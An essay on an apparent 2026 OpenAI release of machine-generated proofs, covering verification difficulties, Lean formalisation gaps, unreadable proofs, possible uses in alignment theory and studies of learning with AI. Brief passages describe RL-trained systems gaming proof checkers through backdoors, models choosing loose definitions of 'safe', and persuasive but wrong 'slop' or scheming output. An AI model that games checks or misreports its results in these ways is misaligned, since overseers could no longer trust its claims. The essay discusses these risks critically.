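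Checking the rest will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Such errors can spread to results that depend on those proofs. For example, the release includes a claimed answer to the famous question of whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

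Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, even for the results with Lean proofs. How much work that takes depends on the problem. One of the most striking claims is about the zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the nontrivial zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2. The model's weaker theorem is that none has a real part above 7/8. The paper runs to 199 pages, but the Lean statement has nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's shared library. A number theorist could probably check those nine lines quickly and then believe the theorem without reading the paper.

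The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, is a more awkward case. The proof OpenAI announced in September also came with a Lean version, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, even if it has changed the argument. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem may hold, but people who study the paper to learn why it's true are reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

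Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem and the whole hierarchy of problems above it. A program has to resolve them to translate the prose faithfully. Mathematicians resolve most ambiguities without trouble because they know the subject, or they write to the author, which helps less when the author is an unreleased model.

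Later that month OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof from the public while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't check the definitions or the steps.

### Correct proofs that nobody can read

Tao had described the difficulty in July, in his talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He divided problem solving into stages and said that AI is already pretty good at the first, which is producing and verifying a proof. After that, someone has to explain the proof, other mathematicians have to find it worth using, and finally it has to reach the textbooks, because engineers and physicists won't dig through recent journals. The Simons Foundation reports that he worried about 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, perhaps not even the people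 who wrote the prompts.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the October release's paper on one of his favorite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Three days after the release, Tao told an audience at Caltech that blindly optimizing for solved problems was now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

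Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, had already made a philosophical argument for this worry in February. They define a proof's epistemic value as its fitness for the jobs mathematicians use proofs for, and argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. To show that it isn't sufficient, they discuss Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can tell you whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent most of their concepts and methods while searching for proofs. The argument against necessity is that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. Hodge's faulty proof about harmonic forms, which better analysts repaired, looks like an example.

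They argue that formal correctness usually goes along with good mathematics only because logicians designed formal systems to capture the arguments mathematicians already accepted. They conclude that producing correct proofs isn't in itself a contribution to mathematics.

This seems too strong for some of the October results. If the theorem about the zeta function holds, number theorists can drop an assumption from many other theorems, whether or not anyone enjoys reading the 199 pages. And some users of mathematics want only certainty. An engineer who asks whether a reactor's software can ever open the wrong valve would be glad of an unreadable proof that it can't, as long as the proof answers the question the engineer asked.

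It is also unclear who will read the proofs. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's release industrial pollution because it uses up the attention that process needs. Their tone is overheated, but Buzzard's experience supports the point, since he had to look at 30 manuscripts to find seven he cared about.

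Tao was more hopeful about unreadable proofs earlier in the year in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A Lean proof comes in exact pieces, so a mathematician can study each lemma alone, recognize the standard ones, and find the one she has never seen. Tao expects that whole professions may form to take giant machine proofs apart and make them more elegant. People had already done some of this with AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. But somebody has to pay for that work, and OpenAI has so far promised to fund workshops and conferences on the major results.

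### Would cheap proofs help safety theory?

Some people hope that machine-written proofs will help alignment theory more than other safety work, an idea called theory uplift. A computer can check a proof in minutes, while an experiment on a large model takes weeks and a lot of hardware. There are also few theorists. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem had no formal proof until other people wrote one out, and one of MIRI's 2016 papers had a gap that its reviewer thought would take considerable effort to fix. A good automated prover might have done either job in a day.

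Provers that are cheap to run could also refute claims. Of the 372 October results, 78 are counterexamples. In alignment, where people have repeated some claims for years without testing them, counterexamples might be more useful than new theorems.

The coherence arguments show how this could work. To state von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in Lean, an author has to list completeness among the assumptions. Anyone who then tried to derive that every agent without a utility function can be exploited would have found that the proof failed, because the theorem isn't about exploitation. They would have seen in 2007 that they were assuming completeness, though they still wouldn't have learned from Lean whether advanced AI systems have complete preferences.

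The opposing argument starts from a remark Tao made in July. He thinks AI does well in mathematics largely because models learn from canonical definitions and mature theories that people spent centuries building. Alignment has no comparable body of work, so a prover has no standard definition of an agent to work from.

Suppose a theorist spends 30% of her time on proofs and the rest on choosing problems, finding definitions and deciding what her results mean. If proofs took her no time, she could get through at most $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, times as much work. The 30% is invented, but Altair says his field is still looking for the right mathematical objects, and a theorist at that stage may spend even less of her time on proofs.

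That calculation probably underestimates how much machines would help, because people also use proofs to find out that a definition is bad. A machine might have found the loophole in ARC's first no-coincidence conjecture in an afternoon. A researcher with five candidate definitions of "goal" could ask for the strangest provable consequence of each, and discard the definitions whose consequences are absurd. She would still have to recognize the absurdity herself, which requires knowing what she wanted the word to cover, just as someone has to decide whether the picture frame that Lakatos's pupils offer as a counterexample is a polyhedron.

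When machines make proofs easier to produce, they also make an old trick easier. Tao told Patel that proof assistants must have no backdoors, because AI systems trained by reinforcement learning are so good at finding ways to get a certificate without a real proof. In alignment, a loose definition is also a backdoor. If engineers ask a model to prove a system safe and let it choose what "safe" means, they are likely to get something like the bank's theorem. People would be wiser to settle the definitions first and keep the final statement short enough to read, like the nine lines about the zeta function.

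People may not even choose the problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed the questions itself, and OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked, Infobae reports. But a model that poses good questions in number theory starts from definitions that everyone accepts, while in alignment the hard part is arriving at such definitions.

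### Plausible and wrong

Most writing about alignment has no Lean version, and much of it couldn't have one. A chatbot can produce a persuasive post about how AI systems will generalize, and no program can reject it. Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) takes up this worry in reply to a post by Wentworth. Wentworth had argued that the most likely route to disaster is "slop", output that looks right to the people who asked for it but isn't, rather than an AI that schemes against its makers. For example, a company might ask its AI to solve alignment for the next, more powerful system, get a convincing answer with a mistake that nobody there can spot, and go ahead.

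Demski found this plausible. He concluded that making AI systems less prone to slop could help safety, even though it would also make them more capable, which safety researchers normally try to avoid. His argument depends on how much of the problem is slop, because better reasoning might only make a scheming model better at deception.

LessWrong has faced a mild version of this problem. In March 2025, after a rise in posts that looked machine-written, the site's moderators set a policy for them. They asked authors who write with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, as a rough guide, and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. That comes to 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post. This is enough time to catch clumsy phrases and invented quotations, but not to find a missing assumption like completeness, which skilled readers took years to notice in the work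 of sincere writers.

Asking another AI system doesn't settle the matter. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked ChatGPT about at least one of the high-profile October results, which another OpenAI model had produced, and ChatGPT called the result "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the mathematics can't tell which model is right. In mathematics she can at least wait for a Lean proof.

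### Learning from proofs you didn't write

With a good enough prover, anyone can pass Tao's test of supplying an exact argument on request. A beginner can type in her guess and get back a formal proof that she can't read. A better test would be to ask her, without the machine, which assumption matters most and what goes wrong if you drop it. Avigad's account of understanding as a set of abilities supports this approach.

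Tao doubts that a mathematician who has always delegated her proofs would be able to answer. He told Patel that mathematicians have used problems to build intuition about what is true and what is provable, and that "just getting the answers right away may actually inhibit that process". He himself lets AI make plots, search the literature and fix the size of his parentheses, but he said that he still worked on the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper. He also recalled learning clever tricks when he was younger and finding six months later that he couldn't reconstruct them, which is why he started writing them down. If Tao forgot arguments he had understood, a student is unlikely to remember much of one she has only looked at.

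The best experimental evidence comes from schools. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In four mathematics sessions, some classes practiced with only their notes and textbook, others had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group had a tutor version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. On a later exam taken without help, the students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, though they didn't seem to notice that they had fallen behind. The tutor group did about as well as the students who had only their books.

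Adults who are learning something new may have similar trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted programmers weren't reliably faster either. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who only took its code.

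Neither study gives much direct evidence about research. The students practiced school exercises over a few sessions, and the programmers had a single short task. Mathematical intuition takes years to develop, and nobody has followed a group of doctoral students who delegate their proofs. But the finding that losses went unnoticed fits Tao's old worry that people can stop progressing without knowing it, as well as what Kahneman and Klein say about confidence.

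Delegation is probably much less risky for people who have already been through the rigorous stage. An analyst who has proved a hundred convergence theorems loses little if a machine proves the next one, and she can tell when the theorem is subtly misstated. Those who haven't started the rigorous stage are at risk, and they also have the strongest reasons to delegate. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had already solved entire research programs, and that young researchers had had little time to adapt. In alignment, a newcomer on a short grant who needs to publish will find it hard to spend three weeks on a lemma that a machine can prove in a morning.

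She could use the machines more like the tutor in the Turkish trial, by writing the proof herself and using Lean to find the line that fails. Lean's feedback is quick and clear, the kind that Kahneman and Klein think trains intuition. This would train her judgment about proofs, but she would still need real systems and colleagues willing to argue with her to test her definitions and improve her judgment about them.
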